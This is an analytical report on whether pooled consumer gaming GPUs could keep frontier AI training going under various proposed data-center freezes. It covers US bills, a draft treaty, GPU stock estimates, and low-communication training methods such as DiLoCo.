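# Whether consumer hardware could sustain frontier-relevant AI progress during a data-center freeze

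## What a data-center freeze would stop, and what it would leave running

A data-center freeze is any rule that stops companies from building AI data centers, enlarging them, or using them to train new AI models. AI data centers are large halls of specialised chips, and all the best-known AI systems come from them. The rationale for a freeze is that the most capable models have needed enormous amounts of computing, so restricting the machines would also hold back the models. But millions of people own gaming computers with graphics cards (GPUs, or graphics processing units) that do the same kind of arithmetic as AI training, and in principle they could pool those cards over the internet. Whether this consumer hardware could keep AI advancing at the frontier, meaning at or beyond the level of the best existing models, depends partly on the cards and partly on the freeze, since proposals with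 similar names differ a great deal in what they would leave running.

Congress may soon have to take a position on a data-center freeze. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. Two weeks later, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* cites a Data for Progress poll in which 63 percent of voters backed a pause on construction of at least a year. Much of the opposition concerns electricity bills, water and noise, and a building ban would address those complaints even if AI kept advancing. People who fear the models themselves need a freeze to slow AI progress, which gaming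 cards could help sustain.

### Measuring training

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, until its answers improve. The arithmetic this takes is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures how much computing went into a model, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works. Lawmakers use the total because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit abilities directly, but they treat computation as the available proxy in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper is a draft treaty to halt the development of AI smarter than humans,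 a policy advocated by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where they work.

Chip speeds are usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia chip for data centers. Scher and colleagues set one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

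By the treaty drafters' figures, sixteen H100s running in a faster 8-bit format at 50% utilization would perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. At that rate they would need twenty years for 10^25 FLOP, which a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform in a little over a day. One gaming computer, with a third to a tenth of an H100's speed, would need roughly 100 to 300 years for 10^24 FLOP. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, a level that about 30 models had passed by 2025.

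Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training is any training after that, whether fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, which does not change its parameters. If a developer publishes the parameters, the model is open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

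### A moratorium on construction

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. Its opening findings list warnings about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that the technology wipes out humanity. The clause with legal force would halt only the "construction or upgrading" of AI data centers, new or existing, until Congress passed laws on AI safety, the sharing of economic gains, power bills, community consent and union jobs, and expressly ended the moratorium. The bill would not shut down data centers that are already running or limit what their owners train there.

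The bill defines an AI data center as a facility on a single site or connected sites, with one owner or operator (or several under common control), that meets either of two further tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second is that it has more than 20 megawatts of power capacity and either liquid cooling or server racks that can each take 20 kilowatts or more. Gaming computers in separate homes fall outside this definition, however many work together, because they have different sites and owners.

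The government would also learn little about training. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, and could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The reports would have to cover topics such as water use, cooling chemicals, wages and noise, but not which models the owner trained or how much computing it used to train them.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), showed it still in committee at the end of August, and in mid-November its supporters were still asking for a vote. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto it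 if it passed.

New York began a one-year pause on new hyperscale (very large) data centers in July, and Texas froze environmental permits and grid connections for data centers in August while it audits them, according to Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), an opinion article that strongly opposes all of these measures. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that, from January, states whose Democratic leaders favor expanding or extending such pauses will account for 45 percent of planned American capacity. Goldman expects the pauses to be short.

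All of this is about future capacity. Frontier companies would keep every chip they had installed when a construction moratorium began, and consumer hardware would be a small addition to that large stock of better machines. The largest sites hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. By MIRI's ratio, it would take somewhere between 300,000 and a million consumer computers to match the raw speed of one such site, before any loss from connecting them over home internet lines. A developer with a site that size could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run, ten times GPT-4's threshold, in about twelve days at the pace worked out above. That pace is optimistic, but even at a quarter of it the developer would have no use for gaming cards.

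A long moratorium could change that. The bill leaves unclear whether "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with new ones. If it does, American data centers would age while stores kept selling new gaming cards. The effect would be small after one year but might matter after ten.

Data centers abroad would probably matter sooner. S. 4214 would bar exports of computing hardware to countries without comparable laws if the buyer means to use it in an AI data center or otherwise to train or deploy models at scale, but those countries would keep the chips they already have. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up.

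### A cap on training runs

A freeze can instead allow data centers but limit what they are used for. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Live Trading News reports that the pause would cover every AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations and would forbid any further training, modification or fine-tuning of those systems. That figure needs some caution because it comes from an opponent of the bill, and the sponsors' one-page official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no number of operations. Neither version had had a hearing or a vote by early November.

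If the reported threshold is right, data-center owners could keep running existing models and train as many new ones below 10^25 FLOP as they liked, on the best chips available. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size would be legal. Models of that size would also grow more capable with each generation, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The bill would reportedly have the new agency's head adjust the threshold every year for that reason. Developers content to stay under the threshold would therefore keep using data centers.

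The people who might turn to gaming cards are those who want to exceed the compute limit undetected, and they have other options. Live Trading News cites a 2025 governance paper which warned that a developer could evade a compute threshold by splitting one training run across several cloud providers. Rented data-center chips are faster than gaming cards and have much better network connections. Gaming cards are the better option only if the authorities monitor cloud companies closely and do not, or cannot, monitor homes.

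Two of the rules, though, would apply directly to what people do at home. If the reported wording is accurate, a hobbyist who fine-tuned an open-weight model that had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train would be breaking the pause, even if the fine-tuning took one evening on one graphics card. The permanent ban also applies to persons as well as companies. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, regardless of the size of the machine that produced it. Individuals who break either rule could face up to 20 years in prison.

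### A treaty on chips

The MIRI draft goes much further, and consumer hardware would matter most under it. It is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits both training and chips. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility and could use only approved methods. The coalition would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 limit slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 to leave a margin for better methods.

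To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared and monitored facility, and each country would have 120 days to find and register all such sets. The monitored data centers could keep serving existing AI models but could not do frontier training, since inspectors would check what the chips were computing.

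The treaty would leave sets of 16 H100-equivalents or less unmonitored. The drafters chose that limit partly to spare households, since very few individuals own that much hardware and a few old gaming consoles fall far below it. By MIRI's ratio, the limit corresponds to about 50 to 160 consumer computers. Home machines would therefore stay privately owned and unregistered, while nearly every large cluster came under inspection. Gaming cards would then be the largest stock of AI-capable computing outside inspection, whereas under a moratorium they would compete with data centers that are still running. This doesn't establish how large or usable that stock would be.

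The draft would still make pooling the cards illegal. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second (more than a home connection provides), or if their owners have "networked" them to "perform workloads together". That last condition covers a volunteer project spread over several hundred homes, even with slow connections. The draft also restricts research into decentralized training, the technique such a project would need. Enforcing these rules against small clusters would be much harder than writing them, and may not be possible.

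The draft also leaves unclear what would happen to new gaming cards. It defines AI chips broadly enough to include GPUs and other hardware that people can repurpose for AI, and it would have inspectors track newly made AI chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared facility. Read literally, these provisions might end ordinary sales of powerful graphics cards. The draft leaves the precise definition to an annex, so the stock of consumer cards might keep growing under the treaty or stop at whatever people owned when it took effect.

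Even here, gaming cards would not be the only hardware available for AI development. Scher and colleagues name two main threats to their own scheme: countries that stay outside it and secret state projects in countries that join. Either could have data-center chips. People without government backing would be more likely to use consumer hardware.

### What would count as progress

Much of the disagreement over whether gaming cards "could keep AI going" comes from treating two dangers as one. Frontier risk is the danger from a new model with abilities beyond those of any existing system, such as the first model able to design and train its own successor without human help. Proliferation risk is the danger from existing abilities reaching more people, beyond the control of the original developer. For example, a company might let only vetted customers use a model that is very good at breaking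 into computer systems. If an outside group then altered an open-weight model until it was just as good and posted it online, far more people could attack a hospital's network, even though the best model in the world had not improved.

Running existing models cannot be fully separated from developing new ones. If a model that could do AI research on its own already existed, a leaked copy running on private machines might help produce new advances. Scher and colleagues make a similar point when they argue for stopping early. They say that once a model exists that is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which is far more intrusive.

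"Progress" can mean training new models from scratch, improving existing models, or discovering better methods, and the freezes treat these three activities very differently. Training from scratch takes the most computing. Improving an existing model takes much less, which is presumably why the MIRI draft sets its limit for post-training ten times lower than its limit for new models. A better method may come from experiments that are small compared with either, and once someone publishes it, anyone can use it, including whoever still has a data center.

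| | Training new models | Improving existing models | Discovering better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Legal at any size, on chips already in place | Legal | Legal |
| Training cap (S. 5493, H.R. 10538, as Live Trading News reports it) | Legal below 10^25 FLOP | Illegal for models that took 10^25 FLOP or more | No reported limit, except on work with models over the line |
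| Chip treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP; needs approval above 10^22 | Illegal above 10^23 FLOP | Illegal or under supervision if it makes general models much stronger or much cheaper to train |

The American bills contain nothing like the research ban in the last column, at least according to published accounts. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban anyway. They argue that without it, falling compute needs would bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary home computers. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers, and they think nobody should.

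How much the home machines would have to achieve also depends on the risk in question. To create frontier risk, they would have to produce a model better than the best that exists. Proliferation risk requires only that they reach a level somebody else reached earlier, and with open-weight models, much of that work is already done. The difficulty of surpassing the best model depends on the type of freeze. Under a construction moratorium, companies would go on training in their existing data centers, so the best model would keep improving and volunteers would have to overtake it with worse equipment. An effective chip treaty would hold the best model roughly where it stood at signing, so every later gain in methods or home hardware would bring the volunteers closer to it.

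## How much computing power consumer graphics cards hold

### One gaming card against one data-center chip

The hardware in people's homes sets the first limit on any volunteer project. For AI training, Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, is about a fifth as fast as an H100, and the older RTX 4090 is about a sixth as fast. Other published comparisons show a much wider gap or none at all, mostly because they count different kinds of arithmetic.

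A graphics card does arithmetic on two kinds of processor. Shader cores are general-purpose units that each work on one number at a time, with thousands running in parallel. Tensor Cores multiply and add small grids of numbers in a single instruction. According to an Nvidia article on its data-center chips, these operations make up the vast majority of the computation a neural network needs. On shader cores, using 32-bit numbers, an RTX 5090 is faster than an H100, at 104.8 trillion FLOP per second against 67 trillion. But developers train large models on Tensor Cores, using shorter, less precise numbers, and the H100 is much faster at that.

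Nvidia's advertised speeds also overstate how fast its chips can run in training. The H100 datasheet lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, which assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip can skip half of its multiplications because one of the two numbers is zero. This is rarely possible in ordinary training, so the realistic peak, called the dense speed, is half as high, at 990 trillion. For the RTX 5090, Nvidia advertises up to 3,352 trillion operations per second, which assumes both sparsity and 4-bit numbers, usually too coarse for training. The advertised figure is sixteen times the card's dense 16-bit speed.

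Nvidia's technical papers give two different speeds for the RTX 4090. The original paper on the card lists 660.6 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, with running totals kept in 32 bits. The later paper on the RTX 5090 lists half that for the RTX 4090, 330.3 trillion. The H100 is three times as fast as the RTX 4090 by the first figure and six times as fast by the second.

The table compares chips by their dense Tensor Core speed in 16-bit numbers with running totals in 32 bits, which is the fairest comparison for training. The treaty drafters' figure of 990 trillion for an H100 uses the same measure. The B200 is a data-center chip from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and its figures come from Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, an unofficial set of slides.

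| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP per second) | 165 | 210 | 990 | 2,250 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 32 | 80 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 450 | 575 | 700 | 1,000 |

Leading AI companies now widely train with 8-bit numbers. This doubles the speed of the H100 and of both gaming cards (according to Nvidia's later figures), so the ratios between their speeds stay the same, but they perform twice as many FLOP in the same number of hours.

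Gaming cards compare best with the H100 on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. The RTX 5090 reaches more than half the H100's rate. They compare worst on the connection between chips. H100s in one server exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's dedicated link. Two RTX 5090s in one computer exchange data through the ordinary expansion slot at about 128 gigabytes per second, and two in different houses must use a home internet connection, which is thousands of times slower still. Gaming cards also use nearly four times as much electricity as an H100 for the same number of FLOP.

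The gap widens with every generation of data-center chip. One B200 matches nearly eleven RTX 5090s, and the B300, a Blackwell variant with 288 GB of memory, makes up most of the AI computing capacity Nvidia sells, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the computing behind AI.)

MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware fits only the best gaming cards. The RTX 4080, a high-end card from 2022, is at the bottom of that range, with a tenth of an H100's speed. The RTX 3080, released two years earlier, has about a seventeenth. The most common card on the gaming platform Steam in April 2026 was the RTX 3060, a slower card from the same series as the 3080, according to TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth*.

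### How many capable cards there are

Nobody has a census of graphics cards. The market analyst Jon Peddie counted 12 million desktop cards shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 (*Global add-in board market*, 2025) and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). Shipments were lower in early 2024, at 8.7 million and then 9.5 million a quarter, according to figures from Peddie's firm published by TechPowerUp. At those rates, manufacturers shipped roughly 100 million cards between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026. Most of them are too small or too slow to be much use for training, and some replaced cards that their owners then threw away.

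Estimates of the number of graphics cards in use vary widely. Peddie's firm forecast 119 million for 2028 in a report covered by TechPowerUp, and 172 million for the same year in another, cited in PC Gamer's *Gamers are buying fewer graphics cards according to a new research report*. His latest forecast is 193 million by 2030. About 150 million desktop cards today is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be off by 40 million in either direction. Gaming laptops would add to the total, though laptop cards run slower than desktop cards of the same name.

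The best available source on how many of these cards are good enough is Valve's monthly hardware survey of Steam users. A sensible cut-off is 16 GB of memory, since cards with less can hold very little of a modern model. Khan's *NVIDIA's RTX 5050 Finally Crawls Onto Steam's Hardware Survey* reports that 23.5 percent of users in one 2026 survey had 16 GB cards. If the same share holds for all 150 million cards, about 35 million have 16 GB. That is probably an overestimate, because people who play games on Steam are likely to own better cards than people who don't.

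Counting only the fastest models gives a much lower number. In November 2025, 1.09 percent of surveyed systems had an RTX 5070 Ti and 0.96 percent had an RTX 5080, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux usage hits an all-time high in Steam Hardware Survey*. In an earlier survey, reported in Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU*, 0.96 percent had an RTX 4090. These three models add up to 3 percent, or 4.5 million cards, and the RTX 5090 and a few other models would bring the total to about 5 million.

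These percentages are rough, and Tom's Hardware warns that the survey isn't a rigorous measure of the market. For example, in February 2026 the RTX 5070's share jumped by 6.55 percentage points to 9.42 percent, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 seemingly crushes memory shortages to reign supreme*. Across 150 million cards, a real increase of that size would mean people bought about 10 million of one model in a month, when the whole industry ships around 12 million cards of all kinds in a quarter. Valve also admitted that month that it had misreported the memory size of some cards, as NewMaxx (2026) noted in *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*.

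The number of capable cards is somewhere between 5 and 35 million, and 20 million is a fair middle guess. If the average card is as fast as an RTX 4080, which runs at about 100 trillion FLOP per second, 20 million of them have a combined speed of 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or 2 million H100-equivalents. The low and high counts give 0.5 million and 3.5 million H100-equivalents. These totals may be a little high, because the cheaper 16 GB cards are slower than an RTX 4080.

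### Beside the data centers

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world's dedicated AI chips totaled 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. The middle estimate for gaming cards is an eighth of that, and the high estimate is a little over a fifth. Even if all 150 million desktop cards were included and averaged half an RTX 4080's speed, they would total about 7.6 million H100-equivalents, less than half the data-center figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, but this doesn't affect the comparison because newer gaming cards and the H100 both double their speed in 8 bits. The uncertainty in Epoch AI's sales estimates matters more, since most could be off by about 50 percent either way.

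A newer count gives 20.2 million AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing AI treaties. This is a number of physical chips of all speeds, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier total. (Koopmanschap and Barten also mention 15.7 million chips, but those are the ones that Epoch AI could trace to a named owner. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

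The data-center stock is also growing much faster. The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is as much computing power as all 20 million gaming cards in the middle estimate.

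Still, the gaming cards' 2 million H100-equivalents would be nearly three times the capacity of the data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI estimates at about 700,000. The cards would be difficult to use, though, because they belong to 20 million different people.

### What a volunteer run could reach

The total FLOP that a volunteer project could put into one model equals the combined peak speed of the cards multiplied by the share of owners who take part, the fraction of each day their cards are free, the training efficiency, and the length of the run in seconds. Efficiency is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent for a data center, and home computers would usually do worse.

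In the middle case, 0.5 percent of the 20 million owners join, which is 100,000 people. Their cards have a combined speed of 10^19 FLOP per second. The cards run only during the eight hours a day when their owners sleep, so the average speed is 3.3 × 10^18. At 20 percent efficiency, the useful training speed is 6.7 × 10^17. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total is about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

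| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable cards | 5 million | 20 million | 35 million |
| Combined speed (FLOP per second) | 5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^21 |
| Owners who take part | 0.1% (5,000) | 0.5% (100,000) | 5% (1.75 million) |
| Hours a day | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Efficiency | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Total in 100 days (FLOP)** | **1.1 × 10^23** | **5.8 × 10^24** | **3 × 10^26** |
| Compared with 10^24 | 11% | 5.8 times | 300 times |
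| Compared with 10^25 | 1% | 58% | 30 times |
| Compared with 5 × 10^26 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 60% |

The MIRI draft would cap new models at 10^24 FLOP, and the Sanders and Casar bill reportedly sets its threshold at 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any model it lists. Newer models may well have taken more.

The totals range over a factor of almost 3,000, mostly because guesses about how many owners would take part differ by a factor of 350 between the low and high cases. The cards themselves account for a factor of seven. If all 20 million cards ran continuously for 100 days at a data center's efficiency, they would perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Grok 4 estimate. Consumers therefore own enough computing power, but it is unclear how much of it anyone could recruit.

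Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. Epoch AI reports that it peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at that speed would yield about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at perfect efficiency. At 20 percent efficiency, the total would be about 4 × 10^24, close to the middle case. The middle case therefore assumes a project somewhat larger than Folding@home at its peak, running for 100 days. The high case would need nearly fifty times Folding@home's peak, for a cause with less obvious appeal than curing diseases. Payment might bring in more people, and the electricity would cost each of them little. An RTX 4080 running eight hours a night for 100 days uses about 256 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $50 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

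Under the middle case's other assumptions, about 17,000 owners could reach the treaty's 10^24 limit, while reaching 5 × 10^26 would take 43 percent of all owners of capable cards. A well-run online community could plausibly recruit 17,000 owners, but I can't think of a voluntary project that has come anywhere near 43 percent participation.

All of these totals overstate what volunteers could achieve in one respect, because training is less efficient per FLOP when computers exchange data only occasionally than when they share a building. From published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that spreading a run over eight participants instead of one is equivalent to cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5, and that extending the same pattern to 10,000 participants would be equivalent to cutting it by a factor of six. This is a large extrapolation, and the loss might be greater with 100,000 participants.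 If the factor is six, the middle case would produce a model about as good as one trained in a data center with 10^24 FLOP.

### What a freeze would do to the supply of cards

The AI boom is making gaming cards scarcer and more expensive because data centers are buying so much memory that there is a shortage. In February 2026 the RTX 5070 was selling for 15 percent above its $549 list price. TweakTown reports that Nvidia's partners are launching new 12 GB versions of the old RTX 3060 because of data-center demand. Peddie expected the market for PCs and graphics cards to shrink by almost 10 percent in 2026, according to a release published by I-Connect007. But card shipments in the second quarter were 6.6 percent higher than a year earlier, and sales of high-end cards jumped even as prices rose. Peddie thinks people rushed to buy before prices went up further.

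A freeze that cut AI companies' orders would release some chip and memory manufacturing capacity, and much of it could go back to gaming cards. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips as well as the processors in the RTX 4090 and 5090. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make both the stacked high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and ordinary graphics memory. Gaming cards are easier to produce because they use ordinary memory and don't need the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip to its stacked memory. The shortage is in memory, and manufacturers have built up capacity for the stacked kind, so switching those lines to graphics memory would probably take several quarters.

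The factories that make AI chips would produce much less AI computing power if they made gaming cards instead. The processor in an RTX 5090 is nearly as large as an H100's but does about a fifth as much training work. Demand from gamers is also limited. If 50 million cards ship each year, as they do now, and a quarter of them are capable, they add about 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year before subtracting the old cards they replace. Doubling production would raise that to about 2.4 million, only slightly more than Broadcom's TPU shipments in a single quarter. The cards have also been improving more slowly. The RTX 4090 was 2.3 times as fast as the RTX 3090, while the RTX 5090 is only 27 percent faster than the 4090.

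The type of freeze would determine how much capacity it freed. An American construction moratorium would leave foreign buyers in the market, and perhaps American companies replacing old chips. A training cap would still let companies buy chips to run their models. Only something like the chip treaty would idle a large part of the industry, and the governments enforcing it could restrict gaming cards too. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could track every new AI chip, or halt production altogether, because few companies make the essential parts. They don't analyze consumer cards, but TSMC makes those as well. The obstacle would be political, since millions of gamers would have to give up cards that few of them use for AI.

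The line between consumer and data-center hardware is also partly a product decision. Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 4090 and in a data-center card, the L40, which has twice the memory and is only slightly faster. It also sells desktop machines for AI work, some of which come within about a factor of three of a data-center chip on most measures. A small business or an enthusiast can keep one under a desk, and a single machine falls far below the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. If a treaty exempted consumer hardware without limiting its speed and memory, chipmakers with idle factories would have a strong incentive to sell more of these machines, and the private stock could grow much faster than gaming sales suggest.

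## Bandwidth: training one model over home internet connections

To train one model together, gaming cards in separate homes must keep exchanging results. Data centers have dedicated links for this. Alexander Long of Pluralis, which develops training over the internet, puts the speed between machines in a data center at about 500 gigabits per second, compared with about 200 megabits per second (Mbps) over the internet (Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*). Epoch AI assumes only 60 Mbps for homes, a typical consumer upload speed.

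### What the computers have to exchange

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism, in which every participant trains a full copy of the model on different text. In each training step, the participants divide up a batch of text, and each runs its share through its copy, which predicts every next token (a word or part of a word). The participant then computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the prediction errors. The participants average their gradients and apply the same averaged update, so their copies are identical again when the next step begins. Without this exchange, the copies would diverge, and each would be trained on only its own share of the text.

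The gradient is as long as the model itself, which makes the exchange slow:

exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

The factor of 2 is there because each participant sends its own gradient and receives the average. Epoch AI uses DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, as an example. At 32 bits per parameter, one exchange moves about 43 trillion bits, which takes 8 days at 60 Mbps. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, these updates would take about 5,000 years, not counting computation. If each exchange is limited to ten minutes, the model can have at most about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

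The formula overestimates the time for homes that can download at full speed while they upload, but by at most a factor of two. It also leaves out averaging the gradients. No household could download the gradients of 10,000 others, so servers would have to add them up, or participants would have to pass partial sums along.

### Exchanging less often

The most important remedy is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method from Google DeepMind. Each participant trains its own copy of the shared model for hundreds of steps without communicating, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The participants average these changes and apply the result to the shared model as if it were one large gradient. They use momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds, and start the next round from the updated model. With 500 steps between exchanges, they send 500 times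 less data, and the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example fall to ten.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, so averaging their changes doesn't quite reproduce the update they would have made by exchanging at every step. In small experiments this made little difference. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight participants and 500 steps between exchanges. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same compute and data. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Larger models seem to tolerate infrequent exchanges even better, according to *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), which tested gaps of up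 to 300 steps.

DiLoCo also needs more memory, which gaming cards are short of. Ordinary training stores three numbers per parameter, its value and two running statistics. DiLoCo adds the last shared value and its momentum, for a total of five, or 66 percent more. A participant can keep most of the extra numbers in the computer's ordinary memory, since the card uses them only around an exchange.

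### Sending fewer bits

Participants can also round the numbers they send. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the traffic fourfold, and going to 4 bits cuts it eightfold. Many developers already exchange 16-bit numbers, so for them the reductions are twofold and fourfold. Four bits can hold only a plus or minus sign and a rough size, but *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) found no loss of quality when participants sent their changes in this format, as long as each computer kept full precision for its own calculations. Some researchers have gone down to a single bit, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has shown this to work at scale.

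The test conditions were easier than a volunteer network's would be. With two participants, each compresses its change once and the other adds it up at full precision. With thousands, the servers doing the averaging would have to compress the result again before sending it back, and that second rounding could itself degrade training.

Another option, sparsification, is to send only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes. Sending a quarter of them reduces the data by somewhat less than a factor of four, because the sender also has to specify which ones it kept. The results are worse than for rounding. In tests by Douillard and colleagues, setting some changes to zero clearly harmed the model, most of all when they picked the changes at random. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, also got steadily worse results as they discarded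 more of each participant's change before averaging.

Error feedback is meant to repair this. Each participant stores whatever it left out, both the unsent changes and the rounding errors, and adds it to the next round. Suppose a parameter should move by 0.3 in every round, and only changes above 1 are large enough to send. Without error feedback, that parameter would never move. With it, the stored amount grows from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9, and in the fourth round the participant sends 1.2. The change arrives late and storing it takes memory, but it isn't lost. Nous Research, a start-up in this field, based its DeMo training method on a similar idea.

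### Computing during the exchange

In plain DiLoCo, the cards sit idle while their owners' internet connections send and receive the changes. Streaming DiLoCo, its 2025 successor, removes most of this waiting. It divides the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanges them at different times, which cuts the peak bandwidth for a 24-layer model to an eighth. The cards also keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the averaged version into their copy when it arrives. Delays of up to ten training steps raised the loss, another measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2 percent.

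Combined with 4-bit numbers and 100 steps between exchanges, the two tricks greatly shorten training, although neither reduces the total number of bits. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens, conventional training exchanged 441 terabytes and would have taken 109 hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes and would have taken 53 minutes, including 40 minutes of computation, and the finished models were equally good. However, that link is about 17 times as fast as Epoch AI's home connection, and the main experiments had only two participants. Douillard and colleagues say the most needed next step is scaling efficiently to more participants.

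### How the savings multiply

Because these methods reduce different terms of the same formula, their savings multiply. This is what they do to the exchanges in Epoch AI's DeepSeek-V3 example:

| Remedy | Saving | Time spent on exchanges | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5,000 years | |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 500 times | 10 years | Copies drift apart; more memory |
| 4 bits instead of 32 | 8 times | 15 months | None found with two participants |
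| Send the largest quarter | Up to 4 times | Just under 4 months | Lower quality unless error feedback repairs it |
| Compute during the exchange | No fewer bits | Same, but alongside training | Slightly outdated updates |

After all of this, one exchange takes about six hours and moves about 170 gigabytes, and the whole run moves about 80 terabytes through every participant's connection. A project with the 100,000 cards of the previous section's middle case would finish DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic in about seven weeks if it lost nothing to decentralization. The exchanges would still set the pace, but they would slow the run down by a factor of two or so, where naive data parallelism made it impossible. (No gaming card could hold a copy of this model, so the example says something only about bandwidth.)

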